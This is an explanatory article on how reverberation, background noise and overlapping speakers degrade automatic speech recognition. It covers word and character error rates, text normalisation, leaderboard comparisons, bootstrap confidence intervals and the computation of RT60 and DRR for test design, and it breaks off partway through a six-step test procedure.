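# How reverberation, background noise and overlapping speakers make automatic speech recognition fail, and how to measure it

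## How a room, noise and a second voice change recorded speech

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into written words. Dictation programs, caption services, meeting software and voice assistants depend on it. The system is called a recogniser, and the text it produces is called a transcript.

Recognisers do best on near-field speech, which a phone or headset picks up close to the mouth. A smart speaker on a kitchen shelf, or a microphone in the middle of a conference table, has to work with far-field speech from several metres away. According to *Treble10* (2025), which presents a far-field recognition dataset, the direct sound of the voice dominates close to the mouth. Across a room, the microphone receives a mixture of direct sound, background noise and reverberation, which is sound that has bounced off walls and furniture. The voice also weakens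 with distance, as Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition*, so noise from a fan that a headset would barely pick up makes up a larger share of the recording. In many rooms, the microphone also picks up other people talking.

### From sound to words

A digital recording is a sequence of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second for speech, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. A single number carries no information about words, so a recogniser cuts the sequence into short overlapping frames, typically 25 to 128 milliseconds long, and starts a new one every 10 to 32 milliseconds. Frames have to be short because speech changes quickly. Nigam (2016), in *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals*, says that a speech sound stays roughly constant for 10 to 40 milliseconds.

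For each frame, the recogniser computes the energy in each frequency band. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and energy as brightness. A vowel appears as a stack of bright stripes, an "s" as a patch near the top, and a "t" as a short gap followed by a faint burst. Whisper, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI, uses spectrograms with 80 or 128 bands, depending on the version. Some other systems learn features from the raw waveform instead.

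A neural network called the encoder then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe the sound at each moment in the context of the sound around it. A decoder turns the vectors into text. Designs differ in how much each new word depends on the words before it. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main designs.

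The simplest is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. It predicts one character, or a blank, for each time step, then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". Each prediction depends on the audio and on none of the other predictions, which means that CTC by itself learns very little about which words go together. Developers often make up for this with a separate language model, a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. They add its score to the recogniser's own:

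score = log P(text given audio) + α · log P(text)

The weight α sets how much the word expectations count.

Whisper uses an attention-based encoder-decoder instead. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the audio and on every token already written. Training this decoder on transcribed speech gives it an implicit language model. Transducers, which are common in live captioning because they can write while the speaker is still talking, have a similar component that predicts the next token from the previous ones. The newest designs use a large language model, already trained on a lot of ordinary text, as the decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) describes how all of these designs are currently in use. They differ in how strongly they rely on word expectations when the sound is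 poor.

### The signal at the microphone

With two people talking in a noisy room, the recording is a sum:

y = h ∗ s + h₂ ∗ s₂ + n

Here y is the signal the microphone records, s is the target speaker's speech as it leaves the mouth, s₂ is another person's speech, and n is the noise. The terms h and h₂ describe how the room changes each voice, and ∗ stands for convolution. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give the general version for any number of speakers and microphones.

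The term h is a room impulse response (RIR), the recording a microphone would make of a single click in the room. The click reaches the microphone first directly, then as a few distinct reflections from the nearest surfaces, and finally as a dense, fading tail of sound that has bounced many times.

Convolution extends this from a click to speech. Each number in the row that makes up s acts as a tiny click of its own height, and each sets off its own copy of the impulse response, scaled to that height. The microphone records all the copies added together. At time t that gives

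(h ∗ s)(t) = h(0)·s(t) + h(1)·s(t−1) + h(2)·s(t−2) + …

In a simple example, a "word" is two numbers, 2 and 4, followed by silence, and the room has a single reflection that arrives two steps late at half strength. The speaker produces 2, 4, 0, 0, but the microphone records 2, 4, 1, 2 because the reflection arrives after the speaker has stopped. A real room does the same with thousands of reflections. At 16,000 numbers per second, a half-second impulse response has 8,000 entries, and each adds a delayed copy of the speech.

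Testers can use the same operation to add a room's reverberation to speech without recording there. They convolve a dry recording, which has almost no reflections, with a measured or simulated impulse response of the room.

An impulse response is specific to a pair of points, so two people in the same room have different ones, and each person's response changes when they take a step. It also changes with room temperature. The equation treats h as fixed, which Haeb-Umbach and colleagues justify by pointing out that an utterance lasts only a few seconds. For a person who walks while talking, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, use a response that changes along the path. They also filter each noise source through its own impulse response, since sound from a television reverberates as much as a person's voice does, and they add the hiss of the recording device. In the short equation,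 n stands for all of this noise as it arrives in the recording. The equation leaves out later damage such as clipping or phone-line compression.

### Three terms, three kinds of damage

Noise is an addition that usually has nothing to do with the words. An extractor fan makes the same sound whether or not anyone speaks. Its effect depends mostly on its level against that of the speech, which engineers express as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

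SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech ÷ energy of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels (dB), the speech and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the energy of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. The ratio depends on which stretch of audio is measured. Saini and colleagues measure only while the target speaker is talking. If that person talks for half of a clip with steady noise throughout, including the pauses doubles the noise energy and lowers the ratio by 3 dB. They also measure at the microphone, because reflections build up differently from room to room and the levels at the sources don't reliably predict the levels that reach it.

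Noise masks speech in the parts of the spectrogram where the noise has more energy. As the noise gets louder, it masks quiet consonants such as "f" and "t" before loud vowels.

The reverberation term h ∗ s contains only delayed and altered copies of the speech s. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues write that the impulse response of a typical living room takes 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to fall by 60 dB, a time called the room's RT60. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, the remains of one sound spread over the next 30 to 70 frames. The words "cat", "cap" and "cab" differ only in their last consonant, which is quiet and arrives while the loud vowel before it is still reverberating.

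Reflections that arrive within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound help both human listeners and recognisers, according to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues. The harm comes from later reflections, so the balance between direct sound and reflections (the direct-to-reverberant ratio, or DRR) matters as well as the length of the decay.

A speaker who doubles the strength of s raises the speech relative to the noise but also doubles every reflection, so talking louder helps with a fan but not with an echoing room. Nigam argues that methods for removing noise do not carry over directly to reverberation, because reverberation changes from moment to moment along with the speech. Saini and colleagues compute the speech energy in the SNR from h ∗ s, which includes the reflections, so a badly smeared recording can still have an excellent SNR.

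A second voice is a different problem because s₂ is also speech. The equation stays the same if the labels on the two voices are swapped, and nothing in the audio settles whose words are wanted, although loudness and distance may offer a hint. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that a single acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that maps sound to units of language, has difficulty selecting which of several voices to decode. During overlap, when two or more people speak at once, a recogniser that writes a single line of text may follow one voice, switch to the other partway through, or mix words from both. Which of these counts as an error depends on the application. A dictation program should leave out a colleague talking at the next desk, but a meeting transcript should include that colleague's words.

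### Covered words and mistaken words

A second voice can also interfere with a word in two ways, which researchers on human hearing call energetic and informational masking. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* describes energetic masking as two sounds stimulating the same part of the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, at the same time, so that the listener cannot hear one of them. Informational masking is interference that energetic masking cannot explain, and a common form is mistaking someone else's words for the target speaker's. If a door slams as a person says the name in "call Anna", the slam covers the name. If a colleague says "Peter" at that moment instead, the listener may understand "call Peter". This mistake can happen without any overlap in energy, for instance when the colleague speaks in the pause after "call".

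Steady noise shaped to the average spectrum of speech interferes mainly by covering the target speech. Babble from a few talkers also covers it, and listeners can mistake parts of the babble for the target, as *The Effect of Age, Type of Noise, and Cochlear Implants* explains. This confusion tends to be greatest when the voices are alike, such as two intelligible talkers of the same sex, according to *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers*. As more voices join in, they cover more of the target and their individual words become harder to pick out, so the sound of a crowded café is closer to steady noise than the sound of one person talking at the next table.

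An experiment can separate the two effects. In *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016) removed every small patch of time and frequency in which the competing voices had more energy than the target, then rebuilt the sound from what was left. Any difficulty listeners still have with the rebuilt speech comes from covering, because the competing words are largely gone.

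The division is imperfect even for human listeners. One standard comparison plays the competing voice backwards to remove its meaning while keeping its energy. *Noises on* raises the objection that this changes more than the meaning, because natural speech has sharp onsets and slow decays, and reversed speech has the opposite. The terms apply to recognisers only by analogy, since a recogniser has no cochlea and no attention to distract. The distinction is still useful because it separates words that are missing from the usable audio from words that are transcribed accurately but come from the wrong person.

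### Why a damaged word can come out as a sensible one

One might expect a recogniser to leave a gap where it cannot make out a word. Often it writes a different word that fits. The reason is easiest to see in the older textbook formula, which Nigam sets out: the recogniser picks the words w with the highest value of

P(sound given w) × P(w)

The left factor measures how well the words match the sound, and the right factor measures how likely the words are in the language. Modern networks don't separate the two as cleanly, but the formula is still a reasonable guide.

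Suppose a farmer tells an assistant to "bring the goat", and that "coat" is nine times as likely as "goat" after "bring the" (the numbers here are invented). On a clean recording, the sound might match "goat" twenty times as well as "coat", which outweighs the nine-to-one odds for "coat", so the transcript is right. If a passing tractor covers the start of the word, where "g" and "c" differ, the sound might match "goat" only twice as well, and the transcript reads "bring the coat". This error is hard to notice because the wrong sentence is more plausible than the right one, and the transcript doesn't mark where the audio was unclear.

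*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the same account of Whisper, describing its decoder as a language model conditioned on an audio encoder. When the sound provides little or no evidence, the decoder relies on which words are likely, and training has made it good at producing fluent text. At the extreme, the result is hallucination, fluent text that matches nothing anyone said. In an example from *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses deliberately degraded audio, a speaker talks about birds that "still look like a dinosaur", but the transcript replaces the birds with "her" and the dinosaur with "a diamond sword". Accented speech can also trigger hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues report a case in which "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

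Sayed and colleagues distinguish the loss of grounding, when the audio no longer adequately constrains the text, from the form of the resulting output, which may be fluent invention, a repeated phrase, a string of fragments or nothing. Gaps, which a reader can at least notice, can also have other causes. Zolkepli warns that training a model to stay silent on non-speech audio may make it omit real words too. Many systems also run voice activity detection, which discards audio it classes as non-speech before the recogniser receives it.

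### When a language model acts on the speech

Many products act on what someone says, for example by answering a question or placing an order. They can be built in two ways. In a cascade, a recogniser writes a transcript and a text-only language model works from that transcript alone. A speech language model takes in the audio directly, usually along with written instructions. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one form, the speech-aware text language model, in which a speech encoder produces vectors, an adapter converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes its reply from them. Some recognisers now contain much the same parts, but their task is to transcribe speech rather than respond to it.

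In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) builds a cascade in which Whisper transcribes speech and the text model Llama 3.1 answers questions from the transcript. One test question mentions "a mountie at a subway". The mountie, a Canadian police officer, is the clue that the answer is Toronto. Whisper transcribed "a mountie" as "Amante", and Llama, which could not access the audio, answered New York.

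Ultravox is a speech language model built on the same Llama model, and it receives the encoded sound without waiting for a transcript. That could help when the meaning lies outside the words. If someone says "lovely weather" in a flat voice during a storm, a cascade passes on only the words, while a speech language model also receives the tone, the kind of cue that Arora and colleagues say sarcasm depends on. But access to the sound doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and Ultravox gave the same wrong answer as the cascade on the mountie question.

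OpenAI's *Voice agents* documentation gives developers a choice between a single model that interprets the audio, decides what to do and replies in speech, and a chained pipeline in which they can inspect or change the text between stages.

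## Scoring a transcript and setting the baseline

A chained pipeline produces a transcript, which a tester can compare with the words the speaker actually said. The correct text is the reference. The standard measure of how far a transcript departs from it is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words) and I the number of insertions (extra words). N is the number of words in the reference.

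If someone says "turn the heat down in the kitchen" and the transcript reads "turn the feet down in kitchen", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion for seven spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 28.6%.

Before it can count errors, a scoring program has to line up the two texts with as few edits as possible. It fills in a table in which cost(i, j) is the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the transcript. Each entry is the smallest of three numbers:

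- cost(i−1, j) + 1, which treats the reference word as deleted
- cost(i, j−1) + 1, which treats the transcript word as inserted
- cost(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words differ

The last entry is the total number of errors, and the path that leads to it shows which errors they were.

This procedure compares strings of letters and ignores meaning. An assistant can still act on the kitchen request if the second "the" is missing, but not if "heat" is transcribed as "feet". Both errors add the same amount to the score. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, list this equal weighting among the long-standing criticisms of WER, though no alternative has widely replaced it. A system can be much less accurate on names than on other words with little change in its WER. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live dictation systems and found that one of them,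 Deepgram, transcribed 81.4% of names correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so that gap added about 0.2 percentage points to Deepgram's WER.

WER is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of the wording a recogniser gets wrong as the sound gets worse. To find out whether a product still does what the user asked, a tester also needs to count errors separately in the words the task depends on, such as "heat", "down" and "kitchen".

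### Wrong, missing and extra words

Two recognisers can have the same WER but make different kinds of errors. In a text of eleven sentences of eleven words each, a WER of 9% could mean one wrong word in every sentence or one missing sentence. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on English read in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's WER rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live's to only 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from missing words. Zoom left out 28% of them and GPT-Live 1%. That test used only 16 whispered clips from one speaker, but the pattern held across 107 speakers in a public collection called EARS, where Zoom left out 23.3% of whispered words and GPT-Live 0.4%.

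For this reason a test should report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately. Many deletions suggest that the recogniser stopped transcribing or that an earlier step discarded the audio. Many insertions suggest hallucination, or words from another person in the room. These are only hints, because a scoring program can sometimes classify the same mismatch in two ways. If the reference is "a b" and the transcript is "b c", the program can count two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion, and the total is two errors either way. Using one scoring program throughout at least keeps the choice consistent.

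Insertions can also push WER above 100%. If someone says "stop" and the transcript reads "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions against a single reference word give a WER of 400%. An empty transcript would score 100%, so a recogniser that writes nothing can score better than one that invents text. For a clip with no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined. Mansoor and colleagues included ten such clips and checked whether each system wrote anything. Recordings of several speakers need other scores, because a single line of reference text doesn't describe what everyone said.

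### When to count characters

Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. The kitchen request has 33 characters, counting spaces. Changing "heat" to "feet" takes two substitutions, and dropping "the" with its space takes four deletions, so the CER is 6 ÷ 33, or 18.2%. CER is a worse measure than word error rate here because the harmless error counts twice as much as the serious one.

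CER works better where word boundaries are missing or unreliable. Written Mandarin has no spaces between words, so testers usually count characters. Compounds cause a milder version of the problem in some alphabetic languages, because a recogniser may split them differently from the reference. Kuhn and Zimmermann transcribed recordings in 52 languages and found that counting pairs such as "setup" and "set up" as matches lowered the average WER from 27.7% to 25.3%, with much larger drops in some languages.

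A low CER next to a high WER can also indicate that many of the wrong words are nearly correct. Zoom had a WER of 34.6% on Hindi but a CER of 16.3%, and Mansoor and colleagues conclude that many of its wrong words differ from the right ones by only a few characters, for example in the vowel signs. But the ratio alone is weak evidence, because a CER of about half the WER is not unusual. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average CER of 5.1% and an average WER of 10.2%.

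### Making the two texts comparable

A recogniser may write "20" where the reference has "twenty". Scoring that as an error would measure writing style, so testers first normalise both texts by converting them to the same form. The example below applies four common steps in turn to a correct transcript of a spoken request.

| Text after each step | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| No changes: "um set the timer for twenty minutes" against "Set the timer for 20 minutes." | 4 in 7 | 57.1% |
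| Lower case: "Set" becomes "set" | 3 in 7 | 42.9% |
| Punctuation removed: "minutes." becomes "minutes" | 2 in 7 | 28.6% |
| Numbers in digits: "twenty" becomes "20" | 1 in 7 | 14.3% |
| Fillers removed: "um" disappears from the reference | 0 in 6 | 0% |

Halfway down the table, this usable transcript scores the same as the ruined kitchen request. The shifts are also large on real data. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, the average WER fell from 21.83% to 11.29% when the testers ignored case and punctuation, and to 10.16% with a fuller set of rules.

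Many testers use the normaliser that OpenAI released with Whisper. For English, it converts numbers to digits, expands contractions and unifies British and American spelling, among other things. But *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) reports that it splits "a.m." into two words, so "The meeting is at 10 am" scores a 29% word error rate against "The meeting is at 10 a.m." It also merges the spoken list "one hundred, two, one, one" into the single number 10211, so a correct transcript written in digits scores 400%.

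For other languages, the Whisper normaliser does little beyond removing case and punctuation. According to *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024), it also deletes vowel signs in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil when it removes punctuation. A score computed this way would miss the kind of Hindi error that Mansoor and colleagues describe.

The choice of normalisation rules can change which model scores best. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports scores for several versions of Whisper on cockpit speech. Without normalisation, Large did better than Turbo, with 68.49% against 70.20% (lower is better). With the English normaliser, Turbo did better, with 48.88% against 52.08%. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Whisper's developers compared their rules with an independent normaliser to see whether theirs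 favoured their own model. The results were similar on most datasets, but their rules helped Whisper more on three that contain many contractions or numbers. Normalisation doesn't always affect the order much. In the study by Mansoor and colleagues, applying Whisper's normaliser lowered every score on quiet English but barely changed the ranking.

How to treat fillers and false starts depends on what the transcript is for. A language teacher may want every hesitation written down, so *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) replaces each one with the same marker instead of deleting it. Mansoor and colleagues made two references for each English dictation, one with the script the speaker meant to read and one with the words actually spoken, including repeats and self-corrections. Google's Gemini recogniser scored 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the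 spoken words. The spoken words are the fairer reference for a test of noise or reverberation, because such a test measures how well the recogniser picks up what was said.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, is a good example of current practice. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. As of 27 March 2026, the leaderboard compared 86 systems on 12 datasets, with separate rankings for English clips of up to about 30 seconds, longer English recordings and five other languages. Developers submit their scores with the scripts that produced them, and the maintainers rerun the scripts before listing a model. All text goes through a normaliser closely based on Whisper's.

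The leaderboard ranks models by their average WER across datasets. Each dataset counts equally, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. On short English clips, Cohere Labs Transcribe ranked first with 5.42%, and Whisper Large v3 had 7.44%.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that a single dataset or metric is not enough, and their results support this. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 ranked behind six other models on short English clips but had the lowest WER on long recordings, at 7.32% against 9.73% for Cohere's model. Speed can also matter. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B had a WER of 7.40%, two points worse than Cohere's model, but processed audio about five times as fast.

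Small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined an October 2025 snapshot in which 0.11 percentage points separated the top two models. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 and checked whether the model with the better average had a sizeable lead relative to the lead's variation across datasets, won on more than 60% of the datasets, and stayed ahead when any one of the eight datasets was dropped. In 45.79% of pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of these checks. In about a third, dropping one particular dataset reversed the order.

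A model can also achieve a low WER on a public dataset by learning the quirks of its reference texts. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose reference texts contain many errors. Some omit the audible "thank you" in "thank you, Mr President". The six models with the lowest WERs, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors the researchers had identified. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10% of them. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, many models transcribed what was said instead of repeating the errors.

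This complicates tests that add noise to public recordings. Lebryk and colleagues found that noise stopped some models from reproducing the reference errors, while others kept reproducing them under both noise and reverberation. For the models that stopped, part of the rise in WER would come from transcribing the speech more faithfully than the reference does.

Hugging Face has since added about 30 hours of private recordings to the leaderboard, in 11 sets from two data companies. Developers see only averages over groups of these sets, which makes it harder to tune a model to any one of them (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The private sets do not count towards the default ranking. The companies also sell training data, and Hugging Face concedes that a model trained on similar recordings could still have an advantage.

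### Comparing clean and degraded speech

The leaderboard's datasets differ in speakers, vocabulary and speaking style as well as in sound quality, so the gap between a model's WER on meetings and on audiobooks does not measure the effect of the room. To isolate that effect, a tester needs a paired design, in which the recogniser transcribes clean and degraded versions of the same utterances with the same settings, reference texts and normaliser. Adding reverberation or noise by computer makes this easy because the speech is identical in both versions.

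An unpaired comparison can wrongly suggest that noise improves recognition. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems on one set of messages recorded in a quiet room and a different set recorded with a fan running. All eleven had a lower WER on the fan recordings, and Gemini's was 2.5%, against 6.9% for the quiet room. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets.

A paired test gives two error rates, and the increase between them can be absolute or relative. The absolute increase is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is that difference divided by the clean error rate. If noise takes one recogniser from 2% to 6% and another from 10% to 16%, the first has the smaller absolute increase (4 points against 6) but the larger relative one (200% against 60%). The first recogniser's error rate has tripled, but it is still far more accurate in noise. Reporting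 both error rates lets readers calculate either increase.

Relative increases are especially unstable when the clean score is close to zero. If leftover formatting differences add half a point to both scores, a rise from 1% to 6% becomes one from 1.5% to 6.5%. The absolute increase is still 5 points, but the relative increase drops from 500% to 333%.

There are also two ways to average WER over a test. Pooled WER divides all the errors by all the reference words, while the per-utterance average is the mean of the WERs for each utterance. If the recogniser gets a one-word command wrong and a 19-word sentence right, the pooled WER is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, and the per-utterance average is 50%. Pooled WER estimates the share of words lost. The per-utterance average gives every request equal weight, which may suit a voice assistant better, but it is much more sensitive to hallucination, since a few invented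 sentences on very short clips can dominate the mean. Mansoor and colleagues also count failed clips, those with a WER of at least 50%, because extreme values cannot distort this count.

### How certain the difference is

Another set of speakers would have given a somewhat different result. A bootstrap estimates how much the result might vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, describe a version for comparing two recognisers, and it works equally well for one recogniser in two conditions:

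1. For each utterance, record the number of reference words m, the errors on the clean version e₁ and the errors on the degraded version e₂.
2. Group the utterances by speaker.
3. Draw speakers at random until there are as many as in the original test, allowing repeats. Each drawn speaker brings all of their utterances, in both versions.
4. Add up the drawn utterances and compute the increase in WER, Σ(e₂ − e₁) ÷ Σm.
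5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more, sort the results, and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval. If it lies entirely above zero, chance in the choice of speakers is unlikely to explain the increase. To get an interval for the relative increase, the tester computes that ratio in step 4 instead.

Drawing whole speakers matters because utterances from the same person tend to be similarly hard to recognise. An ordinary bootstrap draws single utterances as if they were independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Liu and Peng simulated tests in which they knew the true difference between two recognisers. When errors were strongly correlated within groups of 30 utterances, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time, while the interval from drawing whole groups contained it 95.9% of the time.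 On real meeting recordings, the grouped interval was about twice as wide as the ordinary one, from 1.51 to 2.09 points for an improvement of 1.80.

The right way to group utterances is by what they share, such as a conversation or a recording session. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) gives a method for estimating the groups when nobody has labelled them. A confidence interval covers only the variation that the tester resampled. Mansoor and colleagues note that their intervals for English dictation describe variation between messages, since one person read them all. Similarly, a test with 200 speakers and one simulated room can give a narrow interval for that room, but it doesn't measure how results vary between rooms.

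### Checking the clean score first

Before degrading any audio, a tester should transcribe the clean recordings and compare the WER with a published score for the same model version, the same part of the dataset and the same normaliser. If the two do not match, the tester needs to find out why before going further. The published score must be for the individual dataset, so Whisper Large v3's leaderboard average of 7.44% is unsuitable because it combines eight datasets.

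Some disagreement between scores is normal. Kacprzak and Fraś scored the same Whisper output on English VoxPopuli and got word error rates from 7.64% to 8.77%, depending only on the reference text and how they handled numbers. A larger gap usually points to a fault in the set-up, and the substitutions, deletions and insertions help to locate it. Missing words at the ends of utterances suggest that a script is cutting the files short, while substitutions that mostly involve numbers suggest a problem with the normaliser.

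Such faults don't cancel out when the tester subtracts the clean score from the degraded one. If a script cuts off the last second of every file, the words in that second are already missing from the clean transcript. Noise can't cause further errors on those words, so the measured increase in errors is too small. Published benchmarks need the same check, because a study of reverberation can also start from an odd clean score.

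A surprisingly good score is also worth checking. Lebryk and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's references are wrong, so a model can get a word error rate below 3% only by reproducing some of those errors.

A believable score on clean speech cannot rule out every fault. Mansoor and colleagues measured a WER of 1.1% for the open model Qwen3-ASR on normal speech from the EARS speakers and 32.0% when the same people whispered. They ran Qwen behind their own speech detector, which seems to have caused most of the missing words. When they relaxed the detector's settings on their 16 whispered clips, the share of missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%.

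## Measuring the effect of reverberation

Once the score on clean speech is known to be reliable, a tester can add a room's reverberation to the same recordings and count the extra errors. Rooms differ in how long their reverberation lasts and how strong it is relative to the direct sound, and both affect recognition. A single "reverberant" score therefore applies only to the mix of rooms tested.

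### Early and late reflections

When someone says "kitchen" in a living room, the first vowel reaches the microphone directly, and its reflections from the table and the nearest wall arrive a few milliseconds later, while the speaker is still producing the vowel. These reflections make the vowel louder, and they strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on whether the delayed wave is in step with the direct one. According to *Spatial Reverberation and Dereverberation using an Acoustic Multiple-Input Multiple-Output System* (2024), listeners hear reflections as a colouring of the direct sound if they arrive within about 50 milliseconds of it. Sound travels 17 metres in that time, so in a small room even sound that has bounced several times can count as an early reflection.

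Late reflections arrive after the speaker has moved on to another sound. People speak at three or four syllables per second, so a reflection of one syllable's vowel that arrives 250 milliseconds late overlaps the next syllable. If that syllable begins with "ch", the reflection fills in the brief silence that marks the consonant.

The 50-millisecond boundary is a rule of thumb from research on human listeners. *Fast processing explains the effect of sound reflection on binaural unmasking* (2021) cites estimates between 50 and 80 milliseconds, and *Communication conditions in virtual acoustic scenes in an underground station* (2021) calls it too simple to divide reflections strictly into helpful early ones and harmful late ones. The boundary may be different for speech recognisers, although *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues,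 2025) compares Whisper with people in different rooms.

RT60 gives the speed at which the late sound fades. If the decay is steady, the level drops by

fall in dB = 60 × t ÷ RT60

after t seconds. With an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, the tail falls 24 dB in 200 milliseconds, which leaves about 1/250 of its energy. With an RT60 of 1.0 second it falls only 12 dB, which leaves about 1/16. Doubling the RT60 therefore puts roughly 16 times as much old energy on top of the next syllable.

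That could determine whether a consonant 15 dB quieter than the vowel before it (an invented but reasonable figure) stays visible in the spectrogram. If the tail starts at the vowel's level, the consonant is 9 dB above the tail in the first room and 3 dB below it in the second.

### Why distance matters

The tail rarely starts at exactly the level of the vowel. The difference depends on the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), which depends on where the microphone is. Direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance from the speaker doubles. Reverberant sound arrives from all directions and has roughly the same level across much of the room. Each doubling therefore lowers the DRR by about 6 dB, while the RT60 stays the same. A speaker who turns away from the microphone also lowers the DRR.

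The two measures combine in a simple approximation. After a sustained sound stops, the level of its tail relative to the direct sound is

tail level in dB = −DRR − 60 × t ÷ RT60

The table gives the result 200 milliseconds after a vowel ends.

| DRR | Tail with an RT60 of 0.5 s | Tail with an RT60 of 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| +6 dB | −30 dB | −18 dB |
| 0 dB | −24 dB | −12 dB |
| −6 dB | −18 dB | −6 dB |
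| −12 dB | −12 dB | 0 dB |

If the DRR is 0 dB one metre from the speaker, it is about −12 dB at four metres. In the room with the shorter RT60, moving the microphone that far raises the tail from −24 dB to −12 dB, the same increase as doubling the RT60 while the DRR stays at 0 dB. A reader of a test report therefore needs the distance or the DRR as well as the room's RT60.

### Computing RT60 and DRR

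A tester can compute both from the impulse response. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) documents one way to do this for 53,230 reverberant recordings, made from LibriSpeech audiobook readings and about 5,000 simulated impulse responses.

For RT60, the first step is to square every value of the impulse response h, which gives the energy arriving at each moment. These energies jump up and down too much for a reliable reading. The program therefore adds up all the energy that is still to come after each time t:

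E(t) = h(t)² + h(t+1)² + h(t+2)² + …

This sum can only fall as t increases, so it makes a smooth curve. The program converts the curve to decibels, fits a straight line between 5 dB and 35 dB below the start, and extends the line to 60 dB. If the curve takes 0.25 seconds to cover those 30 dB, the RT60 is 0.5 seconds. The fit starts at 5 dB to avoid the irregular first reflections and stops at 35 dB to avoid the background noise at the end of a measured response.

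DRR compares the energy around the first arrival with all the rest:

DRR = 10 · log₁₀(direct energy ÷ remaining energy)

In the simplified room described earlier, one reflection arrives at half the amplitude of the direct sound. The direct energy is 1 and the reflected energy is 0.25, so the DRR is 6 dB.

In a real response, it is hard to decide where the direct sound ends. Goswami uses a window of 2.5 milliseconds centred on the first arrival, which counts a reflection as direct if its path is less than about 43 centimetres longer. Other researchers include everything up to 50 milliseconds, which can give a much higher DRR for the same room. Even with a single definition, DRR values in Goswami's collection range from −142 dB to 31 dB, and a few extremely low values pull the mean down to 3.3 dB, well below the median of 6.6 dB. Goswami attributes the very low values to weak direct peaks in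 some simulated responses. A ratio of −142 dB means that the window contains practically no energy, and a tester who finds a ratio this low should plot the response before using it.

A third measure, C50, counts the early reflections as useful:

C50 = 10 · log₁₀(energy in the first 50 ms ÷ energy after 50 ms)

If the direct sound has an energy of 1, the early reflections 1 and the late ones 0.5, the DRR is −1.8 dB and the C50 is 6 dB. DRR makes this position look poor because it groups the helpful early reflections with the harmful late ones. *Predicting Word Error Rate for Reverberant Speech* (2020), from Microsoft, cites earlier work that used C50 to quantify the effect of reverberation on recognisers. The thesis *Evaluation of deep-learning speech recognizer in reverberation* compares Whisper's error rates with C50 and other predictors of intelligibility, using impulse responses with different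 amounts of early and late energy. C50 takes no extra work to compute, so it is worth including in the results file.

### Building the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect impulse responses that cover the RT60 and DRR values of interest, either measured in rooms or simulated.
2. Compute RT60 and DRR for each one with the same program, and sort the responses into bins with fixed edges.
3. Convolve every clean utterance with one response from each bin.
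4. Shift the result back by the travel time of the direct sound, so that the words line up with the clean file, and keep the tail at the end.
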